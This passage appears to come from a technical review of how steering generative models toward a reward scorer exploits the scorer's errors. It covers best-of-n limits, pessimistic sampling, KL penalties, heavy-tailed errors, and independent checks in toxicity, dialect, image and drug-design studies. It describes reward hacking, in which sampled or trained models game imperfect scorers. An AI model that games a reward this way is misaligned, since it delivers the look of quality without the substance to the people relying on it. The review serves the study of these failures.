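for n. The left side is proportional to the slope of the average true reward, so a solution marks a peak or a trough. If the reward turns more than once, the solution may be the wrong one, and plotting the whole curve would be safer.

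A controlled test used 60,000 generated summaries of one online post, with the relation between score and quality reversed at the top of the ranking. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10 per cent better than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. A second test followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with 800 prompts and 12,600 responses to each. The scorers had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Gaming was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less data. Tuning λ avoided the collapse in quality but did not raise its peak. In some runs quality fell from the first increase in n, and the best choice was to sample from the prior unchanged.

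### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

A scorer's average error over the prior does not determine how much selection can safely achieve. The result also depends on how often the prior produces good outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by coverage. For a target distribution t that one would like to match, it is

C = Σ t(x) · t(x)/p(x),

the average, over the target's outputs, of how much more likely the target makes them than the prior does. If the target is the prior restricted to correct answers, and one answer in a hundred is correct, C is 100. A large C means poor coverage.

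Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the prior. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method with access only to samples, their probabilities and their scores, there are cases in which the method's average true reward falls short of the target's by at least a quarter of √(Cε²).

For best-of-n, their upper bound on the shortfall is, up to constants,

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²),

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term covers the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as the target, and it shrinks as n grows. The second covers the scorer's errors, and it follows from the n-fold limit. Best-of-n can raise the mean squared error by at most a factor of n, so the average size of an error among the outputs it returns is at most √(nε²). Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss really does grow with n at about this rate.

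The user therefore has to choose n to balance the two risks, but the best n depends on C and ε, which are rarely known for a particular prompt. Even with the best n, the shortfall can be of order (Cε²)^(1/3) instead of the ideal (Cε²)^(1/2). If Cε² is 0.0001, that means 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the target makes no single output vastly more likely than the prior does, best-of-n with the best n comes within a logarithmic factor of the ideal.

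### A weight that grows more slowly

The algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential weight with a linear one. It aims at

p(x) · max( 0, (r̂(x) − c)/β ),

where c is the constant that makes the total equal 1, and β sets the caution. This distribution gives the best trade-off between average score and a different penalty, the χ² divergence. The penalty is half the average of (q(x)/p(x) − 1)² over the prior, and it punishes large increases in a rare output's probability much more heavily than KL does. For small changes the two penalties agree, so β corresponds to 1/λ.

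In the one-in-a-million example, 99.8 per cent of outputs from the exact product with λ = 1 are garbled. With β = 1, the linear weight for a garbled output is 1 + 20/β = 21, so the share of garbled outputs rises from one in a million to 21 in a million. For that share to reach 50 per cent, β would have to fall to 0.00004.

To sample from this distribution, the program draws n outputs and uses their scores to estimate c. It then goes through draws from the prior and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the prior. Extra draws bring the result closer to the target distribution without changing the target, whereas in best-of-n they also select more strongly for high scores. With β near √(ε²/C), the method matches the lower bound of √(Cε²) up to a constant.

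The linear weight also saves computation, because the number of draws it needs grows in proportion to R/β, while rejection sampling from the exponential product can need about e^(R/β) draws. Huang and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that the exponential product can fail to meet the √(Cε²) guarantee whatever its strength.

They tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the unsteered model, with up to 8,192 draws per problem.

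| Scorer (parameters) | Best-of-n | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo (7 billion) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest scorer, best-of-n made the answers worse, and pessimistic sampling prevented this. With the two strongest scorers, best-of-n did little damage. The comparison also somewhat favours pessimistic sampling, because it used the best β while n stayed at 8,192. On two further sets of questions, the margins of error were about 4 to 6 points, wide enough to cover most of the differences. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks narrow the gap between the two methods. When an answer is either right or wrong, the ideal target is the prior restricted to right answers, and in that case best-of-n is nearly optimal.

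### How much selection the training data can support

In 2026 a follow-up to the work of Gao and colleagues asked how the safe amount of selection depends on the data behind the scorer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each response. The scorer's training data consist of M comparisons between pairs, and a response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. For any method that stays within K nats of the prior, they prove that

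gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The proof combines two limits. The first is that a distribution within K nats of the prior can't raise the average of a bell-curve reward by more than σ√(2K), even with perfect information. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The sampler can't do better than the best of those, and the expected maximum of that many bell-curve draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

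If pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ, and moving more than 7.6 nats from the prior cannot increase it. Best-of-n reaches that divergence with about 5,400 draws. Ten times as much data raises the limit only to 4.5σ, which is reached at 9.9 nats. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with log(pM), because a smaller divergence wastes data and a larger one risks gaming the scorer.

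They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in gold reward, both for best-of-n and for exponential reweighting. That is impressive for such a simple model, in which comparisons give no information about responses outside the data. Real scorers do generalise to new responses, which p represents only crudely. The formula also gives an upper bound on the gain, so it doesn't predict how far quality falls beyond the recommended divergence.

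### Errors with heavy tails

The earlier argument that independent errors leave the product's true quality intact assumes that the average of exp(λe) is finite. This fails for every positive λ if the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. If e is also independent of r, Z is infinite and the product doesn't exist. For a real language model, Z is finite because there are finitely many texts of limited length. But when some errors are very large, a few vastly overrated texts can account for nearly all of Z.

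Heavy tails also undermine the KL divergence as a safeguard. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the prior, some distribution has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the prior as close to zero as you like. Suppose the score exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1, so that its average is 2. Raising the probability of a score above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ increases the average to about 22, at a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Only one output in 100,000 changes, so true quality barely changes. With a normally distributed score, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than 0.02 standard deviations.

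Kwa and colleagues obtain a similar result for accepting only outputs that score above a cutoff. If the scorer's errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the cutoff eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back to the prior's average, because almost every accepted output scored high because of error. If the errors have very light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

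They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. One of the reward models gave ambiguous results on random strings of tokens, but such strings are a poor guide to what a chat model would write. An automated search for high-scoring strings found some with slightly higher rewards, but they were extremely unlikely under the prior. Using the best of them for 1 per cent of outputs would move the distribution by 13 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. At that ratio of divergence to reward, a single such string would not have a weight in the product comparable to that of all other texts combined until λ reached about 700.

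These tests covered the scores, and the errors could behave differently, although Kwa and colleagues think this unlikely. Their reassuring results for light tails also assume that errors are independent of quality, which they don't expect to be true of real errors. A user can remove the danger from extreme values by capping the reward. In the one-in-a-million example, a cap of 10 doubles the strength at which garbled outputs make up half of the product, from 0.69 to 1.38. A classifier's log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it is already capped. If the classifier gives typical outputs a probability of 0.5, a one-in-a-million type that it mistakenly gives a probability of 1 needs w ≈ 20 to become as common as they are.

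### Following the scorer's gradient

Best-of-n finds the scorer's mistakes only by chance, but a sampler that follows the scorer's gradient can move toward an overrated region from some distance away. The n-fold limit on best-of-n does not apply to this sampler. Exact guidance would still weight outputs by their probability under the prior, but practical methods approximate the steering term, and some stop using the prior after sampling starts.

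One such family searches for the starting noise that leads an image model to the highest reward. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which use gradients for this search often raise the score through high-frequency artefacts, patterns too fine for people to notice, and that this degrades textures. The paper's own method splits the starting noise into coarse and fine components, leaves the fine ones as they were drawn from the prior, and searches over the coarse ones without gradients. In each round it generates complete images from a batch of candidates, scores them, and moves the search towards the best. The split works because coarse changes in the noise reshape the image, while fine changes of equal size barely affect it.

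Keeping the fine noise fixed may prevent one way of exploiting the scorer, and scoring only finished images avoids scoring errors on half-denoised ones. But the search still shifts the coarse noise towards values that score highly, and it does not correct the scorer's biases about composition or style.

Visible mistakes of that kind do occur. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained image models by reinforcement learning and examined how they exploited different rewards. When the reward predicted human preference, the images converged on a few styles, colours and layouts. When the reward was an automatic check that the requested objects were present, the objects were correct but the backgrounds became simpler or disappeared. These are coarse features, so a search over coarse noise could in principle find them too. However, this evidence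 comes from training, and a sampler with a fixed prior may not exploit the scorer to the same extent.

Liang and colleagues report further improvements from also steering at sampling time with the gradient of their critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a noisy image. The critic starts as a copy of the diffusion model, which was trained on noisy images, so it should make fewer errors from unfamiliar inputs than a scorer built for photographs and applied to blurred reconstructions. But the critic can't correct mistakes in the reward itself, because it is trained to predict that reward.

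### Combining scorers and checks

One defence is to use several scorers, since the others may correctly score an output that one overrates. Suppose four scorers each overrate a different one-in-a-million type of output by 20 and are otherwise correct. Averaging their rewards reduces each error to 5. At λ = 0.8, the four types together then make up about 0.02 per cent of the product. With only one of these scorers, the type it overrates would make up 90 per cent. Taking the lowest of the four scores removes the error, but it also penalises good outputs that any one scorer underrates.

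If all four scorers overrate the same type, neither rule helps. Scorers trained on the same comparisons, or from the same base model, can easily share mistakes. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that reduce gaming. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of their 2023 paper, which Huang and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" gaming.

Scorers for different properties may share fewer mistakes than copies of one scorer. When Liang and colleagues added a human-preference reward to the check for objects, the images kept the objects and regained their backgrounds. Gaming started later and was milder, but it still dominated in long enough training runs, so they recommend stopping early.

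Yes/no checks raise the same issue in a simpler form. Let a be the share of the prior's answers that are correct, and suppose a check accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Among accepted answers, the correct share is

a / ( a + (1 − a)f ).

If 1 per cent of the model's answers are right (a) and the check accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers (f), about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, but it doesn't change this proportion. If the model were right 30 per cent of the time, 98 per cent of the answers that the same check accepts would be correct. For the weaker model, adding a second check with the same error rate and independent mistakes would raise the correct share from 50 to 99 per cent. Using two model judges that accept the same wrong answers would leave it close to 50 per cent.

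### Does a KL penalty only delay gaming?

Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward during training, but that runs with and without it showed similar gaming at similar rewards. They conclude that the penalty mainly delays gaming. Gao and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in language models. The gold reward depended only on the distance from the prior, whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. It allowed a higher score at the same distance without measurably improving the gold reward, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

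Both findings compare training runs at equal scores or equal distances, and neither implies that gaming must eventually appear under a fixed penalty. The penalty fixes λ, and the exact product at a given λ stays the same however long one samples from it. In the one-in-a-million example, every output at λ = 0.5 has a 2 per cent chance of being garbled. A penalty can't separate deserved high scores from mistaken ones, so a user who relaxes it to reach a target score gets the mistakes as well.

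It is hard to know which λ is low enough. If the scorer overrates one output in a million by 20, those outputs start to dominate the samples at λ = 0.69, or at 0.35 if it overrates them by 40. Errors this rare seldom appear in a test set drawn from the prior, so the user may find the threshold only after exceeding it.

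## What do independent checks of the outputs find?

The scorer that steers a sampler is unreliable for evaluating the outputs, because steering favours samples that the scorer wrongly rates highly as well as those that have the intended property. An independent check uses a different measure, such as a second classifier, human ratings or a laboratory measurement. Studies with such checks mostly find that steering achieves some of the intended property. They also find losses that the steering scorer does not detect, and several can't show how much the steering contributed because they lack an unsteered control.

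### Toxicity as people judge it

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of making a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. Two steer a fixed prior. One is a filter that draws up to four continuations of a prompt and returns the first that a toxicity classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none does. The other is the Plug and Play method, which follows a small classifier's gradient at each token. Another approach trains new models on data with toxic documents removed, which changes the prior but not the sampling.

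They scored the outputs automatically with Perspective, a service from Jigsaw that rates comments from 0 to 1 for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Perspective is an independent check on the filter, which used a separate model as its classifier, but not on the training-data method, which used Perspective's scores to choose the documents. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5, and the rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings.

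| Method | Stage | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Filter | Sampling | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Plug and Play | Sampling | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Strictest data removal | Training | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

At least three annotators rated each of 300 continuations per method. They also found less toxicity after detoxification, and their average ratings largely tracked Perspective's. They rated the steered text about as grammatical and comprehensible as the unsteered text, but Welbl and colleagues had discarded degenerate outputs of the Plug and Play method beforehand.

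Perspective's highest scores were much less reliable. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after strong detoxification most were false positives. For example, a model that combined the strictest data removal with the filter produced a description of a beer with fennel pollen that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons that scored 0.95. The evidence is most limited for the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods, because only three of its continuations scored above 0.75.

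Even when steering doesn't exploit the scorer's errors, false alarms can come to outnumber correct flags, as they can in yes/no checks when correct answers are rare. If a classifier flags 80 per cent of toxic texts and 1 per cent of harmless ones, reducing the toxic share of outputs from 10 to 0.1 per cent lowers the share of flags that are correct from 90 to 7 per cent. The steering has worked, but a further fall in the classifier's score would be weak evidence of a further fall in toxicity.

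The filter shows little sign of exploiting errors in its own classifier. The classifier's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 on unsteered text and 0.62 on filtered text. The filter made at most four draws per output, so it had little chance of hitting the classifier's rare mistakes.

Human ratings are also imperfect. Agreement between the annotators was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the instructions didn't make clear how to rate sarcasm, quotations or neutral reports of crime. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) disputes Welbl and colleagues' description of Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities. According to the newer paper, a score does not match the prevalence of toxicity, its severity, or the share of annotators who would agree. Perspective also rates each text without its context, and its provider has retrained it without notice, so scores from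 different years may not be comparable.

Perspective API will close at the end of 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so later studies will need another way to measure toxicity. Weng and colleagues already supplemented it with GPT-4o-mini, which rated each prompt's 25 continuations together for toxicity, fluency and diversity.

Newer studies give reasons for caution about results that come from a single model or lack a control. *UniDetox* (2025) found that how well DExperts worked varied considerably between language models. Its own method detoxifies a model with specially selected text from GPT-2 XL, but ordinary text from GPT-2 XL also made other models less toxic. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) tested guidance for rewriting toxic text, which is a different task from steering a sampler. People preferred the unguided rewrite in 39 of 60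 cases and the guided one in 15. They preferred the guided rewrite in 14 of the 30 comparisons for strongly toxic texts, but in only one of the 30 for mildly toxic texts.

### Dialects and mentions of minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, steered GPT-2 Medium separately with Plug and Play, GeDi and a filter that returns the least toxic of ten continuations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments. They measured each altered model's perplexity on existing tweets. One set of harmless tweets was in African American English, and a second expressed the same content in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. A third mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

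Plug and Play multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Even without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With GeDi, this ratio grew as the steering got stronger and reached almost 400.

Crowdworkers compared 30-token continuations from the altered models with continuations from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. They rated the text from every method less toxic than the original's. More than 80 per cent found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. They also rated the text from all three sampling-time methods less fluent, but not the text from the fine-tuned model. Quality was lower still on the African American English prompts, where they preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half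 as often as on the White-Aligned prompts.

Xu and colleagues attribute these losses to the scorers' training data. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the identity words with toxicity. This is the group-dependent scorer error described earlier, which grows as steering gets stronger. The same unfamiliarity could also have affected the crowdworkers who judged the steered text.

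Measurements by Welbl and colleagues support the diagnosis. Perspective gave scores above 0.5 to 27.9 per cent of tweets in African American English and 15.4 per cent of White-Aligned tweets. When they used such tweets as prompts for their unsteered model, at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic for 72 per cent of the African American English prompts and 59 per cent of the White-Aligned prompts. But human raters found almost equal toxicity after the two kinds of prompt, with averages of 0.11 and 0.10. Each average came from 100 continuations, so the comparison could have missed a modest real difference.

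Biased scores alone do not explain how far perplexity rose. In the exact product q at strength 1, Z is at most 1, so for a text of n tokens

perplexity under q / perplexity under p ≤ s(x)^(−1/n).

Here s(x) is the classifier's probability that the text is harmless. If a 20-token tweet scores 0.01, its perplexity can rise by a factor of at most 1.26. A factor of 4.3 would require a score of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. For tweets of ordinary length, most of the loss under Plug and Play must therefore come from a higher effective strength or from sampler error, which can build up at every token.

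Welbl and colleagues use this kind of bound to warn that, although a large rise in perplexity is evidence of harm to a group, a small rise does not rule it out. If a filter accepted each text mentioning a female actor with a probability of only 10⁻⁸, such texts would almost vanish from the output. Yet perplexity on a 100-token text about an actress would rise by at most 20 per cent, because the filter applies its penalty once per text, not once per token. Xu and colleagues report no perplexity for their filter because it acts after generation, although it too changes the distribution of outputs.

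The other losses that Welbl and colleagues report come from removing training documents. Models trained on the remaining documents fitted text about female actors and Hispanic Americans less well, and their fit worsened more on African American English than on White-Aligned English. Among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1 to 30.2 per cent. Because removing documents changes the prior, these figures do not measure the effect of steering an unchanged prior with a scorer.

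### Newer evidence on dialect

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows the same problem in newer scorers and priors. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on paired texts in African American Language and mainstream English. The models predicted human preferences 4 per cent less accurately on the dialect, often preferred the mainstream version, and favoured mainstream replies even when the prompt was in the dialect. A sampler that multiplied a prior by such a reward would produce less of the dialect than the prior alone, even if it sampled exactly from the product.

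The prior may already have the same bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, preferred standard English continuations even after text in African American English. One cause may be that the dialect is rare in the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work in which it made up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major data sets, partly because quality and toxicity filters had removed it.

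Steering can also favour a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested a method that adds a fixed direction to the network's internal activations during sampling. The method improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative from prompting, other decoding methods or fine-tuning. It also largely preserved fluency in standard English.

Removing a model's safeguards may not reduce how much it adjusts its language to a user's dialect. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored one on questions in African American English. The uncensored version's explanations scored 11 per cent higher on a reading-ease formula, which means simpler language, and the paper interprets this as a stronger adjustment to the dialect. The removed safeguards were part of the model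 itself, so the result does not show how a separate toxicity scorer would affect outputs during sampling.

### People's choices between steered images

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, asked people to choose between images from different steering methods. Like the noise searches described earlier, MIRA adjusts the noise that goes into one image rather than sampling from the product distribution. It does this by following the reward's gradient for 50 rounds, with a penalty that discourages moving the image far from what the original noise would have produced. Its main competitor, DNO (Direct Noise Optimization), limits changes to the noise itself. Zhai and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image.

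In the first human study, 100 participants compared images of animals from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both methods had steered towards a high aesthetic score.

| Image model | Reward | MIRA's opponent | People preferring MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | DNO | 80.30% |
| SDXL | HPSv2, a model of human preferences | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | ReNO, a similar method for one-step models | 63.35% |

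DNO's images had the higher average aesthetic score, yet people preferred MIRA's four times out of five. So at least some of DNO's extra reward did not reflect an improvement that people could see. The failure was obvious with an artificial reward for dark pictures, where DNO produced almost black images without the requested white cat. The much narrower margin on SDXL could be due to the newer image model, the reward or the prompts, since all three changed.

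Zhai and colleagues also measured drift from the prior. On their own measure, MIRA stayed near zero while DNO moved steadily away. That measure is a poor independent check because MIRA's penalty minimises it directly. It can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence, because it is a difference between two squared lengths. CMMD, a distance between two sets of images, is a better check because neither method optimises it. Zhai and colleagues used it to compare steered images with 900 unsteered ones, 20 for each of 45 prompts, and found a distance of 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO. Less drift does not necessarily mean a better approximation of the product, because the product differs from the prior.

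All three human studies compared one steered method with another, so they don't show whether people preferred MIRA's images to unsteered ones. The language model GPT-4o made that comparison and chose MIRA's images in up to 90 per cent of cases. But it was instructed to consider the reward as well as realism and the prompt, so its judgement was not fully independent of the steering goal.

GPT-4o also compared MIRA's outputs with those of methods that select among several candidates, at equal computing time. For the aesthetic reward, MIRA won 24 of 45 comparisons against best-of-50 and 17 of 45 against DAS, a particle sampler. With so few prompts, neither result is clearly different from a tie. MIRA did much better on the artificial brightness and darkness rewards, winning 73 to 82 per cent of comparisons against these two methods and two others.

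### Antibodies in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can check a predicted property directly. In *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion*, Gruver, Stanton and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model of the sequences of antibodies, which are proteins that bind to particular targets, as the prior. The scorer was a set of networks that predicted how well cells could produce each design (expression) and how strongly the design would bind. The reward was the expected improvement over the designs already measured.

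The sampler only approximates its stated target, the exponential product. At each denoising step, it moves the network's internal activations up the reward's gradient, with a KL penalty for departing from the model's original prediction. It uses the scorer's gradient to choose which positions to change in existing antibodies, called seeds, and then edits them.

The team tested 374 designs in three rounds, based on 20 seeds for four targets, and retrained the model after each round. In the last round of 56 designs, the averages across targets were as follows:

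| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Designs that cells could produce | 99% |
| Designs that bound to the target | 40% |
| Producible designs with a higher yield than the seed | 43% |
| Binding designs that bound more strongly than the seed | 21% |

Every target had several strong binders, which had a median of five changes from the seed. But the last two percentages are shares of smaller groups. If we ignore the averaging across targets, about 22 of the 56 designs bound to their target, and only about five bound more strongly than the seed. Since the aim was to improve existing antibodies, the 60 per cent that did not bind were a substantial loss.

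In the second round, expression fell sharply, mainly because the sampler deleted parts of the antibody's structural framework. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to a KL penalty that was too small, which gave the prior too little influence. In the third round they raised the penalty and fixed the sequence length, and expression recovered. Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the higher penalty.

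In a computer test, they compared their method with two genetic algorithms, which improve designs through repeated mutation and selection. All three used the same predictor. One genetic algorithm raised the predicted value fastest, but after two rounds its designs were too unlike natural antibodies to be expressed reliably. The other reached that limit after four rounds, while the guided sampler stayed within it for 16. The limit came from experience with expression, so the comparison has some connection to real measurements, but the predicted values still came from the steering scorer.

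In the main paper, Gruver and colleagues describe no laboratory test of unguided edits to the same seeds, so the expression and binding rates can't show how much the guidance contributed. In another computer test, unguided replacements at well-chosen positions were a surprisingly strong baseline, which suggests that choosing the positions mattered much more than guiding the replacements. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose eight positions out of 300, but only 38 billion ways to fill eight chosen positions with the model's 21 symbols. The scorer's gradient had chosen the positions for that baseline, however, so it was not a fully unguided control.

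The laboratory results also don't test how closely each measured value matches its prediction. A design can bind more strongly than its seed but less strongly than the scorer predicted.

### Staying where the predictors are reliable

Designers of small molecules often rely on predictors trained on measured compounds, and a generator can find unfamiliar molecules for which the predictions are too favourable. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) presents DyRAMO, a method that restricts the search to molecules that resemble each predictor's training data. DyRAMO uses a generator trained on 224,153 known molecules and searches for high rewards by repeatedly extending promising partial molecules, rather than sampling from the product distribution.

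The test case was a cancer drug that should block the protein EGFR, resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. A separate model predicted each property. DyRAMO measures the similarity of two molecules as the number of structural features they share divided by the number found in either. For each predictor, the generated molecule's similarity to the nearest molecule in the training data must reach that predictor's threshold. If it does for all three, the reward is a geometric mean of the predicted properties, so one poor value lowers the whole reward. Otherwise the reward is zero.

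Thresholds that are too strict can exclude every molecule, while loose ones let through unreliable predictions. DyRAMO therefore runs the generator with different combinations of thresholds and looks for one that gives both high similarity and high rewards. After 40 runs, it selected thresholds of 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for passing through membranes.

Without the restriction, the generator still reached high predicted values, but its molecules looked very different from the training data and from known EGFR blockers. With the restriction, many designs contained a structure typical of known blockers. Yoshizawa and colleagues interpret the unrestricted results as reward hacking. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not measure the new molecules in a laboratory, and some of the unfamiliar ones might have worked.

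The best outside evidence for DyRAMO comes from known drugs. After approved EGFR drugs were removed from the predictors' training data, DyRAMO still generated one of them, gefitinib. Another test removed 777 molecules that were similar across the three data sets, and DyRAMO recovered some known blockers with high measured activity. These results show that the restricted region contains real drugs, but they don't give a success rate for new designs. The molecules were removed only from the predictors' data, so the generator may have learned from the same drugs. The similarity rule also requires some related molecules to remain in the predictors' data.

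A user who wants a product distribution could apply the same restriction by multiplying in a yes/no check that accepts only molecules that resemble the training data. This would eliminate an overrated type of molecule outside that region at any λ, whereas lowering λ would only make it rarer. The check would also reject good molecules outside the region and miss prediction errors inside it. Very similar molecules sometimes differ greatly in activity, which chemists call an activity cliff, so resemblance to the training data does not guarantee an accurate prediction.

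Replacing the predictors with docking programs would reduce dependence on training data but introduce other weaknesses. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how generators trained by reinforcement learning can attach long, flexible carbon chains to a molecule. The chains touch more of the protein and improve the docking score, but they make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes.

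## How can one measure the distortion and find its source?

Most measurements of a steered model combine the effects of the intended shift, scorer error and sampler error. To separate these, developers can change the sampler while keeping the scorer fixed, and judge the outputs by a standard not used in the steering. A made-up example with known answers helps show what each measurement would detect.

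### A hypothetical chatbot

Suppose a company's chatbot answers complaints with four kinds of reply, and a reward model steers it. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

| Kind of reply | Share in the prior | Reward | People who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt but correct | 0.600 | 0 | 50% |
| Polite and correct | 0.300 | 1 | 90% |
| Rude | 0.099 | −1 | 10% |
| Empty apology | 0.001 | 3 | 10% |

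The reward model makes one mistake. An empty apology is long and courteous but ignores the complaint, so it deserves −1, the same as a rude reply. The exact product, with this mistake included, changes with the strength λ as follows:

| λ | Average reward | Approval | Empty apologies | Entropy over the four kinds | KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 58% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0 |
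| 1 | 0.57 | 71% | 1.4% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 74% | 4.4% | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 72% | 12.5% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 44% | 55.0% | 0.83 | 3.49 |

### What each measurement shows and misses

The average reward rises in every row, so one can't detect the mistake from it. Human approval, which stands in for any held-out scorer, peaks near λ = 1.5 and then falls. Zhai and colleagues found such a conflict in a real system when they varied the penalty that keeps MIRA's images close to the prior's. A larger penalty lowered the reward but raised CLIPScore, a separate measure of how well an image matches its prompt.

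The most direct test is to count the outputs in known groups, but it only covers groups that someone has thought of, and it needs enough outputs. At λ = 1, for example, a sample of 100 replies has a 25 per cent chance of containing no empty apology. As a rule of thumb, a group that never appears among n outputs could still have a share of up to about 3/n.

Entropy hardly changes in this example, even when apologies have replaced most of the correct replies. Measures of diversity show how varied the outputs are, but not what they are, so it also helps to measure how closely the outputs resemble the desired ones. In their molecule task, Loula and colleagues measured how similar the generated molecules were to one another and to the target collection. Resampling improved both diversity and resemblance to the target.

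The prior's log-likelihood, the average of log p(x) over the outputs, picks up text that the prior would rarely write. It would probably catch garbled replies but could miss a fluent apology. It is also only one part of the divergence. If m is the distribution that the sampler draws from and H(m) is its entropy, then

KL(m‖p) = −H(m) − E_m[log p(x)].

Suppose the prior's replies have an average log-probability of −60, and its most likely reply has −10. A sampler that always returns that reply has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the prior, even though it raises the average log-probability by 50, which looks like an improvement.

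The KL divergence from the prior includes both lost variety and unusual outputs. It measures the total change in the distribution, wanted or not, so the company cannot judge from a value of 0.94 nats alone whether the result is good.

### Estimating the distance from the prior

If a sampler draws one token at a time from known probabilities, as a mask does, a program can compute m(x) and average log(m(x)/p(x)) over the outputs. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in this average. It replaces the log-ratio for each sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. The expected total stays the same, but the total varies less with which tokens the sampler draws.

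Lipkin and colleagues note that the exact divergence for a mask at each step is −log z(h), where z(h) is the normaliser. In the three-digit example, where a valid text has exactly one 1, these terms sum to 1.04 nats on average. The exact product is 0.98 nats from the prior, and the mask's sampler error accounts for the other 0.06.

m(x) is harder to get from best-of-n and particle samplers. A common alternative is to draw samples from the prior, apply importance weights w = exp(λr), and measure the weighted set. This needs no special sampler, but it can fail without visible signs.

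### Effective sample size

The usual check on a weighted set is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size (ESS) equals N if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. It is meant to be the number of draws from the product itself that would be about as useful as the N weighted draws.

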